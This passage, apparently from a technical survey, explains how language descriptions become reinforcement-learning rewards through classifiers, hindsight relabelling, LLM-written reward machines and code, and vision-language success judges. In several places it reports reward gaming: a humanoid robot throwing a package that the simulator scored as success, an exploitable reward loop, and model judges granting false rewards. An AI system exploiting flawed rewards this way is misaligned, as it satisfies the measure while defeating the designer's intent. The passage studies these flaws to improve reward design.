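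One set of tasks had 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the best agent trained on a hand-written reward. Checked against that hand-written reward, the model was up to 99.5 per cent accurate, but its false-positive rate was between 20 and 50 per cent in the first 20 million steps. The researchers suspect that these early mistakes helped the agent, because it could learn from easy rewards before the model's false-positive rate fell.

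The method needs a lot of examples. Success on the spatial tasks fell to 60 per cent with 8,000 pairs, and the best results required more than 100,000. In a second set of tasks, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes. The researchers wrote no reward function for these tasks and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent built the right shape in 92 per cent of episodes with four blocks but only 24 per cent of those with eight, where blocks of another colour got in the way.

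The instructions still came from templates, with a formal grammar producing the spatial ones and a fixed list of 36 instructions for the shape tasks. A program also generated the pictures of finished shapes, so someone still had to define in code what each shape looks like. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that people could label images instead.

### What workers saw a robot do

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) used human descriptions of 3,000 recordings of a robot arm at a desk with drawers. The recordings came from the trial and error of another learning agent. Two workers described each recording as a command, with no template. Their instructions were to describe only what the robot had successfully completed. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, they should write something like "Reach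 to the marker".

Of the 6,000 descriptions, 1,699 were unique. After the researchers removed recordings in which workers saw the robot do nothing or couldn't tell what it was doing, 1,600 were left.

The resulting classifier, LOReL, takes the first image, the current image and a sentence, and estimates whether the change between the images fulfils the sentence. Nair and colleagues made matching examples by pairing images from the first quarter of a recording with images from the last quarter. They made mismatched examples by using images from a recording with a different description and by reversing a recording. The reversed examples teach the model that a drawer has to go from closed to open, not just be present.

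The robot used a second model to predict the images that various action sequences would lead to, and carried out the sequence with the highest score. It succeeded in 66 per cent of trials across five tasks, with ten trials per task. Nair and colleagues then removed parts of the data preparation one at a time.

| Data preparation | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66% |
| No reversed recordings | 36% |
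| No extra matching examples from the first and last quarters | 32% |
| No removal of "do nothing" and unclear recordings | 26% |

Fifty trials per row give only a rough estimate, but these differences are large. Without reversed recordings, success fell to zero on moving a stapler and opening the right drawer, while the two tasks that only involved reaching for something were unaffected. In a simulated version with 50,000 recordings of a single scene, omitting reversed recordings lowered success by only one percentage point, while omitting the mismatched descriptions lowered it from 56 to 27 per cent.

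A recording paired with a different description to make a mismatch may actually match that description. The two most common descriptions in the robot data were "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer". Because these count as different, a recording of the left drawer opening can be labelled as a failure to open it. Nair and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error and found that the classifier still worked.

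This design is much closer to a completion test for "get the key", because the key disappears from the room when the agent takes it. But two images don't show what happened between them. Nair and colleagues say that their classifier can't represent "close the drawer slowly", and it has the same problem with "watch out for the skull".

### Instructions written during play

In *Ask Your Humans* (Chen, Gupta and Marino, 2020), people wrote instructions as they played a game, whereas people in the studies above described behaviour afterwards. The player gathers materials on a small grid and crafts an item such as an iron ingot. Each worker typed an instruction, carried it out, then typed the next one. This produced 5,601 games and 35,901 instructions for 14 items.

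A game contained about six instructions on average, each covering four or five actions, so the data include the kind of intermediate steps that "Get the key" leaves out. Workers chose their own wording, but Chen and colleagues partly prescribed the size of the steps. They showed workers a stir-fry recipe as a guide, told them not to write things like "press left 2 times", and made them repeat the level if their instructions were too sparse or too detailed.

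A network learned to write the next instruction based on the current state of the game and to choose actions that followed that instruction. It then trained further with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward only when it finished an item. It succeeded 69 per cent of the time on average on 35 items for which it had seen no demonstration and received no reward, compared with 55 per cent for an agent with the same demonstrations and rewards but no language.

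The language here helps the agent decide what to do next, but no step earns a reward. The data could also be used to reward steps, because each press of "Done" marks when a person considered an instruction fulfilled, which is the label required for a completion test.

### Relabelling failed attempts

When the workers in Nair and colleagues' study described a missed grasp as "reach to the marker", they turned a failed attempt into a correct example of a different task. Hindsight relabelling does this systematically. When an agent fails to follow an instruction, a person or program identifies what it did achieve, and the attempt is added to the training data as a success at that task. For example, if an agent sets out for a key but dies after reaching a rope, its attempt still shows how to reach the rope.

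The method was first used for goals that are themselves states, such as a block's position, so the new goal could be read directly from where the attempt ended. Language makes this harder. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) points out that many sentences can fit the same state, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow", and that there is no ready-made way to turn a state into a sentence. Most states also aren't worth describing, so *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) looks for moments when the robot interacts with an object.

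*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) showed that relabelling can help greatly when the new instructions are correct. In a 3D room based on the game Doom, an agent might be told "Go to the armor" and walk to a blue torch instead. A program called the teacher then stored the attempt again with the instruction "Go to blue torch" and a reward. It also stored examples with instructions the agent had not fulfilled. With seven objects in the room, relabelling raised the success rate from 8 to 80 per cent. Relabelling only during the first 1 per cent of training worked about as well.

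The teacher was a program that read the game's internal state, so the method still used the templates and detection rules. Chan and colleagues note that a person could be the teacher instead, but that person would have to watch the agent's failures during training.

### Models as annotators

Vision-language models now do most of this work. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to relabel a robot's failures while the robot is still learning. The robot makes several attempts at each instruction, and the learning algorithm compares them. If every attempt fails, the algorithm finds no difference between them and the robot learns nothing.

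When too few attempts succeed, the model receives a video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction that matches what the robot did. It outputs "Nothing" if the gripper never touched an object. In a separate step, it scores each attempt in the group 1 if the attempt fulfils the new instruction, 0 if it does not, and 0.5 if the model is uncertain.

The robot chose its actions while following a different instruction, and the training has to correct for that. The exact correction divides the probability of each action under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. In these long attempts the median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², so most examples would have had almost no effect on training. Xu and colleagues instead use only the ratio for the current step, whose median was 0.94, and accept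 a small bias.

When a real robot arm was asked to put a green container in a bowl, its success rate rose from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent without relabelling. At first the robot often grabbed a roll of tape whatever the instruction was, and relabelling let it use those mistaken attempts as practice at moving tape. The new instructions needed no template or detection rule, but a person still judged whether the container was in the bowl.

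Models also annotate on a scale that would be very expensive with people. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Instruct Your Robot*, used a vision-language model to describe more than a million existing clips of robots at about $0.0011 per description. Chen and colleagues paid workers $0.65 a session, or very roughly ten cents per instruction, although the pay also covered playing the game.

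Kim and colleagues had the model write up to four descriptions of each clip, covering the motion, the scene, the position of the arm and the purpose of the step. They gave these to robot controllers as extra input, not as a reward. On 17 kitchen tasks, a controller trained with only the short task names succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Adding descriptions of motion raised this to 46 per cent, while adding descriptions of the arm's position lowered it to 38 per cent. The success rate reached 49 per cent when a small additional model learned to write a suitable description for each task.

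These success rates don't measure how often a person watching the same clip would agree with the model. The closest figure comes from Xu and Wu's study, where 96 per cent of model-written instructions passed inspection, but that model was told what the task was. Working out from a video what a failed attempt achieved is harder, so the figure may not apply here.

Xu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the accuracy of their labels. Using a vision-language model about one-eighth the size preserved most of the improvement, so the method doesn't depend on having the best annotator. But labels that are merely plausible for the scene aren't enough. When the team swapped the new instructions between groups of attempts on a task that involved closing a microwave, and changed nothing else, success fell from 94 per cent to zero.

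They name label quality as a limit of the method and recommend better filtering and light human checks. These checks matter more because the same model writes the new instruction and then judges whether the robot fulfilled it. If the model mistakes a gripper hovering over a cup for one holding it, it can repeat the mistake when judging, and the robot gets a reward for lifting a cup it never touched.

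## Having a language model split a description and write the tests in code

Someone who writes "Get the key, but watch out for the skull" leaves out eight of the nine steps that the Stanford team had to list. A language model can fill in many such missing steps because its training text covers games, kitchens and workshops. It can also write code to test whether each step is complete.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot arm and its task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They ask for a single answer containing a list of steps, a function that reads the robot's state and returns the number of the current step, and another function that scores progress. On two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, the trained robot succeeded nearly every time,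 while the methods they compared it with stayed below 15 per cent. Every step has to consist of a verb and a noun, as in "Grasp object", so the system still uses a sentence template, but the person who sets the task doesn't have to.

### Why a list of steps is too little

A list of steps is enough when each step follows the last and the current state shows how far the agent has got. Descriptions often don't meet these conditions. "Fetch the key or the sword" has two acceptable endings. "Carry boxes to the van until the shelf is empty" keeps returning to its first step. "Watch out for the skull" applies during every step, so it has no place in the order. Sometimes the right next step depends on an earlier event that the current state doesn't show.

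*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a case of this last kind. In a simulated kitchen, an agent carries apples and eggs to the sink, and the user wants it to fetch a different kind of item each time. GPT-4o wrote some "flat" reward functions, which depend only on the current state and action, and others with two levels. The upper level rewards the choice of the next subtask, taking into account the previous one, and the lower level rewards how the agent carries out a subtask.

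Among the policies that still completed the task, 87.5 per cent of those with two-level rewards followed the user's rule perfectly, compared with none of those with flat rewards. The flat reward code often referred to a nonexistent variable for the last item delivered.

Two levels helped even on a task that a flat function could check. In a cooking game, the user wanted the tomatoes chopped first, then the onions, then the lettuce. A flat function can check this order from the state of the ingredients, but the code is intricate. Only 10 per cent of the flat policies got the order right, compared with 93 per cent of the two-level policies. People who watched videos of the agents rated the flat policies 1.70 out of 5 for following the order and the two-level policies 4.47.

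The comparison slightly favours the two-level version, because its prompts separated the user's wishes about order from those about manner, while the flat prompts mixed them. The method also still requires a good deal of manual work, since it starts from a fixed list of subtasks, each with its own completion reward. A description can change how the agent goes through these subtasks but can't add a new one. The upper level's memory goes back only one subtask.

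### A reward machine for the key and the skull

A reward machine has a longer memory. It is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events happen. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simple version over a set P of propositions as

⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

where

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the state in which the machine starts
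- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode
- δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state
- δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward.

Here σ is the set of propositions that are true at that moment. If the agent's latest action a takes the environment from s to s′, the labelling function L gives σ = L(s, a, s′). The machine then outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ), where u is its current state, and moves to state δᵤ(u, σ). In the general version, δᵣ returns a reward function for the current state instead of a single number.

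The same move in the game can now earn a reward in one machine state and nothing in another, so the agent has to see the machine state u as well as the game state s. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that treating each pair (s, u) as a single state gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms still work.

For the Montezuma sentence, two propositions are enough to start with. *Key* is true when the agent has the key, and *skull* is true when the agent touches the skull.

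| Machine state | Condition | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | skull | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | key and not skull | done | 1 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a machine with nearly the same structure for a robot that has to deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations. Failure needs no penalty, because an agent that fails loses the reward it could still have earned. The machine also defines "watch out" as not touching the skull. Being near it is allowed, so the agent can still take the route along the floor.

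This machine is correct but just as sparse as the game. An untrained agent needs steps in between, and each one becomes a machine state:

| Machine state | Moves on when the agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | stands on the right-hand platform, beyond the rope | 0.1 |
| u₁ | stands on the floor | 0.1 |
| u₂ | is on the left-hand ladder | 0.2 |
| u₃ | has the key | 1 |

Each of the four states also has an arrow to "failed" for touching the skull. If no condition holds, the machine stays in its current state. Before discounting, an agent that reaches the floor and then touches the skull earns 0.2, and one that fetches the key earns 1.4. No arrow leads back to an earlier state, so the agent can't collect any reward twice. The machine can also represent an alternative as a second arrow out of a state, and a repetition as an arrow to an earlier state.

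Each row contains everything a rewarded subtask needs except the description. Entering the state starts the subtask, the condition tests whether it is complete, and the arrow points to the next subtask.

### Going through temporal logic

Instead of drawing the machine, a system can translate the sentence into a formula and let a program build the automaton. Linear temporal logic is the usual choice. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and the running example becomes

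(¬skull) U key

or "no skull until key".

Language models translate requirements into logic fairly well, but their mistakes matter for warnings. In the 2026 study *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, models often wrote an if-then condition in the wrong direction. One requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models often included the rule for the speaker and left out the rule for the listeners, or the reverse. The same mistake would keep the instruction about the key and drop the warning about the skull.

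*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that success falls as the formula and its matching automaton get larger and as the formula's time operators nest more deeply. Sentence length had a less consistent effect, so a short request with a complicated structure can be harder than a long, plain one.

*LTLGuard* (2026) improves small models a lot by restricting their output to valid grammar and adding relevant examples to the prompt. The models with the least knowledge of temporal logic gained most. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with a classifier, which builds the formula by picking from a fixed set of answers to each question. On three benchmarks, the classifier matched or beat the best language models that run locally, with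 up to ten times less computing time and energy.

A correct formula determines which attempts count as successes, but it leaves out the rope, the floor and the ladder because they weren't in the sentence. To include them, the language model has to add steps of its own and decide how much reward each one earns.

### How ARM-FM writes a machine and its tests

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the whole machine. This model, the generator, receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It is instructed to reward progress along the way, use as few states as possible and define events as true-or-false conditions, never as button presses.

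A second model, the critic, checks the result against a list of possible faults: missing events, states the agent can't reach, setbacks without a penalty and rewards the agent could exploit. It either approves the machine or lists changes for the generator to make in another attempt. A person can take the critic's place in any round.

The generator then writes the labelling function as a set of short Python functions, one for each event. The function for "has_key" checks whether the agent is carrying a key. Another critic compares these functions with the machine.

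In one test environment, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a green square. The finished machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1.0 for reaching the square. If the agent drops the key before opening the door, it loses 0.2 and the machine goes back to the first state.

ARM-FM also supplies the missing description. The generator writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "Pick up a blue key", and an embedding model turns the instruction into a list of numbers that the policy receives with its observation. Similar instructions get similar numbers, as "mug" and "cup" do in BERT, so an agent that can fetch a red key has a head start on fetching a blue one.

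The agents using these machines learned tasks on which ordinary agents got nowhere:

- MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. On three long tasks, the agent with a machine reached near-perfect reward. A plain agent, one with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself made no progress.
- Craftium is a 3D world modelled on Minecraft, where the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. With the machine it consistently completed the sequence, in a landscape that changed every episode. Without it the agent hardly got started.
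- Meta-World consists of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The machine raised success on most of the tasks tested, compared with a reward for finishing only.

Each result is an average of three training runs. In another test, one agent trained on up to ten tasks at once, and its success rate stayed high only when it received both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. With rewards alone, it had no information about which step was current.

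The embeddings also let an agent solve a new task without further training by following a new machine made of familiar steps. Creus Castanver and colleagues demonstrate this with individual examples, all in the same kind of grid world. The examples are evidence that the agent can recombine familiar steps, but they provide little evidence about whether this would work in a different game.

### Which machines were right, and who fixed the others

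Creus Castanver and colleagues compared language models of several sizes by having them write machines, test code and instructions for 1,000 grid-world tasks. Larger models produced correct results much more reliably, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was among the best. Mistral-Small, however, was better at writing a valid machine than at writing the code to go with it.

Another language model from the Qwen family graded the code, so these scores measure whether a model rated it as correct. Training an agent on the code would be a stronger test.

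People had to step in for three of the seven listed environments or task groups. In one MiniGrid task, the machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up. In another, the rewards were too far apart, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms. In Meta-World, the rewards were for the right events but in the wrong amounts, so the robot grasped the object and stayed there until someone rescaled them.

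The Montezuma machine above has a problem like the forgotten key. If training continues after a lost life, an agent that dies from a fall in state u₂ starts again at the top of the room, but the machine stays in u₂, where the next reward is for reaching the left-hand ladder. The agent then gets no reward for most of the route. The machine needs an arrow back to u₀ for dying, and that arrow has to subtract the 0.2 already given, or the agent could earn it again after every death.

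Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop in the machine yields a net positive reward and the final reward outweighs everything before it. They state that all their machines meet the first condition, but the published Meta-World machine doesn't. It gives 0.20 for coming near the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then deducts 0.40 for letting go and returns to the start. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping therefore gains the agent 0.20. Fifteen rounds total 3.0, slightly more than the 2.9 the machine gives for the whole task. Nothing indicates that a trained robot found this loop, but two critics, one of them sometimes human, had missed it. Returning to the "near the object" state after a drop would remove the gain.

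Other errors are easier to spot. In the printed Craftium machine, the reward for stone is attached to an arrow that doesn't exist. The trained agent learned the whole sequence, so the version used in training presumably gave the reward correctly. A MiniGrid function that should detect whether the agent has entered the goal room checks whether it is in the leftmost five columns, under a comment that begins "Example check", so it works only when the goal room is on that side.

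A program could find the profitable loop and the missing arrow because the machine is a small graph, but the column test needs a person who knows the map.

### Revising reward code after training

Most systems that write rewards in code have no automaton. They ask for one function that takes the simulator's state and returns a number. Text2Reward (2023) wrote such functions in Python from a description of the goal, and people who watched the trained robot could ask for changes. Eureka (2023) replaced those people with a search:

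1. A language model reads the task and parts of the environment's source code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. A separate agent trains on each candidate.
3. The system keeps the candidate whose agent did best on a fixed measure, such as success rate.
4. The language model sees how each component of that reward changed during training, and writes a new batch.

With its original settings, Eureka ran five rounds of 16 candidates each, or 80 training runs for one reward function. On standard movement and manipulation tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by experts.

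Such a search works only as well as its feedback. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave Eureka a task in which a humanoid robot must walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The robot threw the package instead. The simulator counts that as success, and the reward statistics don't distinguish a throw from a push.

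Their own system splits the instruction into subtasks and gives each one a component of the reward. After every round of training, a vision-language model watches videos of the robot, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. In one round, the robot leaned its torso against the package. The model gave 0.5 for hand contact, rewrote the subtask to require both hands, and changed the code so that pushing earned reward only while both hands touched the package. The robot reached full success within two rounds, but its behaviour at that point scored only 0.30 for matching the instruction. By the end, that score had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

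Across four humanoid tasks, the new system scored 0.70 for matching the instruction and Eureka scored 0.47, but Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than the new system's 42 per cent. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, their matching scores were close, at 0.95 and 0.87. A language model assigned the matching scores too, so they need more caution than the success rates.

Lee and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time on two tasks. Watching the videos raised the match from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the task into subtasks added only 0.02 more, but it raised success from 83 to 100 per cent. This suggests that the subtasks mainly helped the robot learn, while the videos accounted for most of the improvement in the match.

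*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains two robots to coordinate, one subtask at a time. A language model drafts several sequences of subtasks, merges them into one and writes a reward function for the first subtask. A vision-language model then checks the trained policy. If the policy passes, training moves to the next subtask. If it fails, the vision-language model uses plots of each reward component to suggest how to revise the reward function, up to three times.

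In one example, two arms had to raise a pot by 5 centimetres but never did. The code squared the height in metres before multiplying it by 80, so a 5-centimetre lift earned a reward of 80 × 0.05² = 0.2. The arms lifted the pot after a revision removed the square, raised the weight to 200 and halved the reward for balance. With these changes, the same lift earned 200 × 0.05 = 10.

| Method | Pass through a gate | Climb a seesaw | Lift a pot |
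|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 78% | 59% | 95% |
| Subtasks in sequence, no revision | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| CRAFT's final rewards, no sequence | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Eureka | 83% | 15% | 41% |

These success rates come from the best three of five attempts. On the seesaw, two of CRAFT's five attempts ended with no success. Eureka also had only nine training runs here instead of its usual 80. Still, the third row shows that good rewards did little when the robots faced the whole task from the start.

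The inspecting model judged 35 final policies and got 30 right. In all five errors, it rejected a policy that worked, which led to extra training but no false reward. But only 23 of the policies were actual failures, so the result is compatible with a model that wrongly accepts up to about 12 per cent of failures. Choi and colleagues also found that the model relied more on numerical data about the robots' positions than on the pictures.

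If the language model rewrites the whole function each round, it may drop a useful component from the previous one. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores components separately, estimates how much each contributes, and returns to the previous collection when every new variant does clearly worse than the best so far. It beat strong earlier methods by 25.2 per cent on locomotion tasks and 6.6 per cent on manipulation tasks, and its results varied less from round to round.

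The form of the reward matters for generated code, as it did for hand-written bonuses. Zhang and colleagues normally reward progress with potential-based shaping. When they used the progress score itself as the reward, the robot's total reward kept rising while its success rate rose and then fell.

### What code cannot test

Language models have replaced the programmer who wrote the detection rules, but someone who knows the environment still has to prepare the variables and functions that the rules use. ARM-FM's prompts list the variables available to the code, including the agent's position and the object it is carrying. CRAFT's prompts include a ready-made function for the tilt of the pot.

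Montezuma's Revenge has no variable called "carrying". The game keeps its state in the console's 128 bytes of memory, and someone has to find out which bytes record the key and the player's position. The alternative is a template matcher, which requires the same kind of manual work that the Stanford team did. A real robot has only its sensors, and Choi and colleagues used a motion-capture system to locate their two walking robots.

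Some conditions are hard to write as rules even when every variable is available. A simulator may represent a towel as hundreds of connected points, with no single number that indicates whether it is folded. A rule that requires opposite corners to be close together can also accept a crumpled towel. Similarly, a rule for pouring liquid has to specify how many drops may miss the glass. Creus Castanver and colleagues allow an event test to query another model instead of running code, and *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a vision-language model to determine from images which propositions hold.

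The automaton has finitely many states and uses one for each number it counts, so it can count only up to a number fixed in advance. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can read only the top entry. In one example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. The machine puts each move on the stack as the agent goes in, and removes it when the agent retraces it on the way out.

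The extra memory makes learning harder, because the policy has to cover every possible content of the stack. A stack that records up to ten moves in four directions has about 1.4 million possible contents. In the maze, the agent needs only the top entry to choose its next move, which leaves five cases, counting the empty stack. Machines with counters, introduced in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), can express even more with two or more counters, but the number of cases can grow just as fast.

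Everyday descriptions rarely need any of this. "Put all the fruit in the bowl" can be tested without counting, because the single proposition "no fruit is outside the bowl" works for any number of pieces. Choosing the right propositions usually matters more than having a stronger automaton.

### A wrong split of the Montezuma sentence

A wrong split can be valid code and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a language model reads "Get the key, but watch out for the skull" as three steps:

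| Step | Completion test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Climb down the ladder | the agent is on the middle platform | 0.2 |
| Avoid the skull | the agent is at least 40 pixels from the skull | 0.3 |
| Get the key | the agent has the key | 1 |

The second test succeeds as soon as the first one has, even though each step sounds reasonable and each test checks what its name describes. This is because the skull is on the floor, far below the middle platform. The agent therefore collects 0.5 for climbing down a ladder. It gets no further reward to guide it from there to the key, and no arrow leads to failure if it touches the skull later.

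In training, the game score would stay at zero while the average reward climbed quickly to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a graph, that reward curve looks like an agent that has learned half the task. A log of each step would show the first two succeeding in almost every episode, one time step apart, and the third never succeeding. A step that always takes a single time step is probably a condition that the model misclassified as an action, and it belongs on an arrow from every state to "failed".

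Another mistake would produce a different pattern of failures. The key hangs on the left, so a model that looks at the picture might send the agent straight across from the middle platform. The hand-written route takes a detour because the agent would fall if it went straight across. An agent following the model's route would complete the first step but never the second, and its deaths would cluster at the platform's left edge.

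Both mistakes keep the agent from reaching the key, so they show up in the game score. But the score doesn't show when the agent finishes the task in a way the description ruled out. Montezuma's Revenge itself punishes contact with the skull, so ignoring the warning might do little harm there. Lee and colleagues' simulator had no such rule to protect the package. The robot that leaned on the package succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and its reward curve would have looked the same as that of a robot using its hands.

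## Judging from images whether a subtask is done

Detection rules need variables to check, but often the only record of what the agent did is a picture, such as the Atari screen or the view from a camera above a robot's table. A vision-language model can compare that picture with a description such as "the player has the key", so nobody has to find the byte of memory that records the key. It can also judge whether a towel is folded or a drink is poured, which is hard to test in code.

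A rule always gives the same result when its variables are the same, but a model's judgment is an estimate that can change with the camera angle, the wording of the question or the number of pictures. The agent trains on the model's wrong judgments as well as its correct ones.

### Done, how far along, or better than another attempt

Researchers use these models to judge whether a subtask is done, score how far along it is, or pick the better of two attempts.

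A reward machine can directly use a judgment of whether a subtask is done, because that judgment determines whether a proposition holds and therefore whether the agent gets the reward and moves on. However, it gives no guidance to an agent that has never finished the subtask.

A progress score can provide that guidance if it serves as the potential in potential-based shaping, but it is harder to get right. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same image can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the task and on what happened earlier. For example, a player on the middle platform in Montezuma's Revenge may be on the way to the key or on the way back with it.

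Preferences are often the easiest judgements to obtain, since a model can usually compare two attempts more reliably than it can score one. But the better attempt may still be a failure, and an agent can't train on a preference until it is converted into a number. The survey describes one method, RL-VLM-F, in which a vision-language model compares pairs of images and a separate reward model learns scores that agree with the comparisons.

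### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

The first methods used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder outputs a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when a caption fits a picture. For a picture o and a description l, the cosine similarity is

s(o, l) = Φ_I(o) · Φ_L(l) / (‖Φ_I(o)‖ ‖Φ_L(l)‖)

where Φ_I and Φ_L are the encoders. The simplest design multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the environment's reward at every step.

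*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robot arms with this kind of reward and tracked where the grippers went. When the task was to close a window, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. When the task was to open a door, the gripper went to where it would have been after opening the door and got stuck there, with the door still shut.

To correct this, Fu and colleagues trained two small networks on top of the frozen encoders to score pictures from successful attempts higher than pictures from failed ones. The environment's success signal identified the successful attempts, so the method still relied on a detection rule.

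Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, had already turned similarity into a completion verdict that needed no such signal during training. They compared the description with a list of other possible goals and calculated

p(l | o) = exp(s(o, l) / τ) / Σ exp(s(o, l′) / τ)

where the sum covers every goal l′ in the list, including l. The temperature τ determines how strongly small differences count. The agent received a reward of 1 if p was above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

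The choice of descriptions on the list strongly affects the reward. Suppose a frame shows the player standing next to the key, and its similarity is 0.29 to "the player is carrying a key", 0.31 to "the player is next to a key" and 0.25 to "the player is on a ladder". With τ = 0.01, the probability for carrying the key is 0.12, so the agent gets no reward. If the designer leaves "the player is next to a key" off the list, the probability rises to 0.98 and the agent gets a false reward at any ordinary threshold.

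Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and place objects in a simulated home, and to open apps on an Android phone. The agents trained only on the model's judgments, and their true success rose along with the reward, though it stayed lower. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate judgments and produced better agents. The wording "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions usually describe pictures and seldom give commands.

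The approach needed no training data from the environment, but an image's similarity to a sentence is often too coarse to separate the steps of a longer task. Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) therefore added example pictures in *Subgoals as Compass*. For DoorKey, one of the grid worlds from the ARM-FM tests, they divided an expert's run into 20 ordered stages and stored two labelled frames from each.

The method compares each new frame with the stage descriptions and the 40 stored frames, and estimates the probability of each stage. The reward is the probability-weighted average of the stage weights, which run from 0 to 19. A frame that resembles none of the stored ones earns zero. With this reward the agent reached near-perfect success within a million steps. It learned nothing useful when rewarded for similarity to the final goal, and adding descriptions of the subgoals without the stored frames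 didn't fix that, so the stored frames apparently contributed more than the descriptions.

Those frames came from someone who already knew the route, as did the Stanford team's list of commands. The method also rewards an agent on every frame for being at a given stage, so the formula doesn't prevent it from waiting at a late stage to collect more reward, although the DoorKey agents did go on to the goal. The method failed on a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, partly because the filter accepted irrelevant frames that looked similar to the stored ones.

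### Asking the model for a yes or no

Newer vision-language models can answer questions, so a designer can ask them whether the task is complete. SuccessVQA (2023) treated success detection as a question about a picture or video.

The word "yes" alone hides how close the decision was, but these models calculate a score for every possible next word. TOPReward (2026), which the survey also describes, asks a frozen model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of "true" as the reward. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model specifically for such verdicts. With scores z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false", its probability of success is essentially

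p = exp(z₁ / T) / (exp(z₀ / T) + exp(z₁ / T))

where T = 0.9, a value fitted on separate data so that the probabilities match how often attempts really succeed. There are also small corrections for each word. A designer who worries about false rewards can require a probability of, say, 0.9 before the agent gets anything, whereas a plain "yes" offers no such setting.

A frozen model needs no new training data to judge from images whether a subtask is done, whereas RoboJev needed 52,598 labelled episodes. Chen tested how well RoboJev judges recordings but did not use its judgments to train a robot.

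### Progress from shuffled frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna et al., 2024) found that a model shown the frames of a video in order and asked how complete the task is tends to return steadily rising percentages, whether or not the robot accomplishes anything. The model can produce these numbers from the order of the frames alone.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) takes 30 frames from a video and shuffles all but the first, which stays in place to mark where the attempt began, because many videos would look equally plausible backwards. The model receives all the frames together and estimates the percentage of completion for each in turn, with its earlier estimates as context. On recordings from one robot dataset, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order of the frames was 0.74 with GVL, but −0.08 when the model judged each frame separately.

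GVL requires no training, though solved examples help. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median correlation was 0.12 with no example and 0.37 with one. Videos of people doing the same task also helped as examples.

Ma and colleagues also used the correlation as a success test, reasoning that failed attempts often contain repeated or aimless movements that are hard to put in order. The test judged 71 per cent of simulated attempts correctly, compared with 62 per cent for a direct question in the style of SuccessVQA. But order is only indirect evidence of completion. If a player follows the correct route through the first room but dies just before reaching the key, the frames are still easy to put in order.

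The method also needs the complete video, so it can score an attempt only after it ends. The researchers mostly used it to select and weight recordings for training. When they weighted real demonstrations by the estimated progress of each action, robots improved on four of seven tasks and did worse on two. Those two had the lowest correlations, so a low correlation is some indication that the scores are unreliable. The correlation is less useful for wiping or stirring, which have no single correct order of frames.

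### Training on successes and made-up failures

Training a model to estimate progress requires labelled examples. Successful demonstrations can provide these without manual labelling, because frame t of a T-frame demonstration can be given the label t/T. But a model trained only on successes may keep giving high scores after the robot drops the object.

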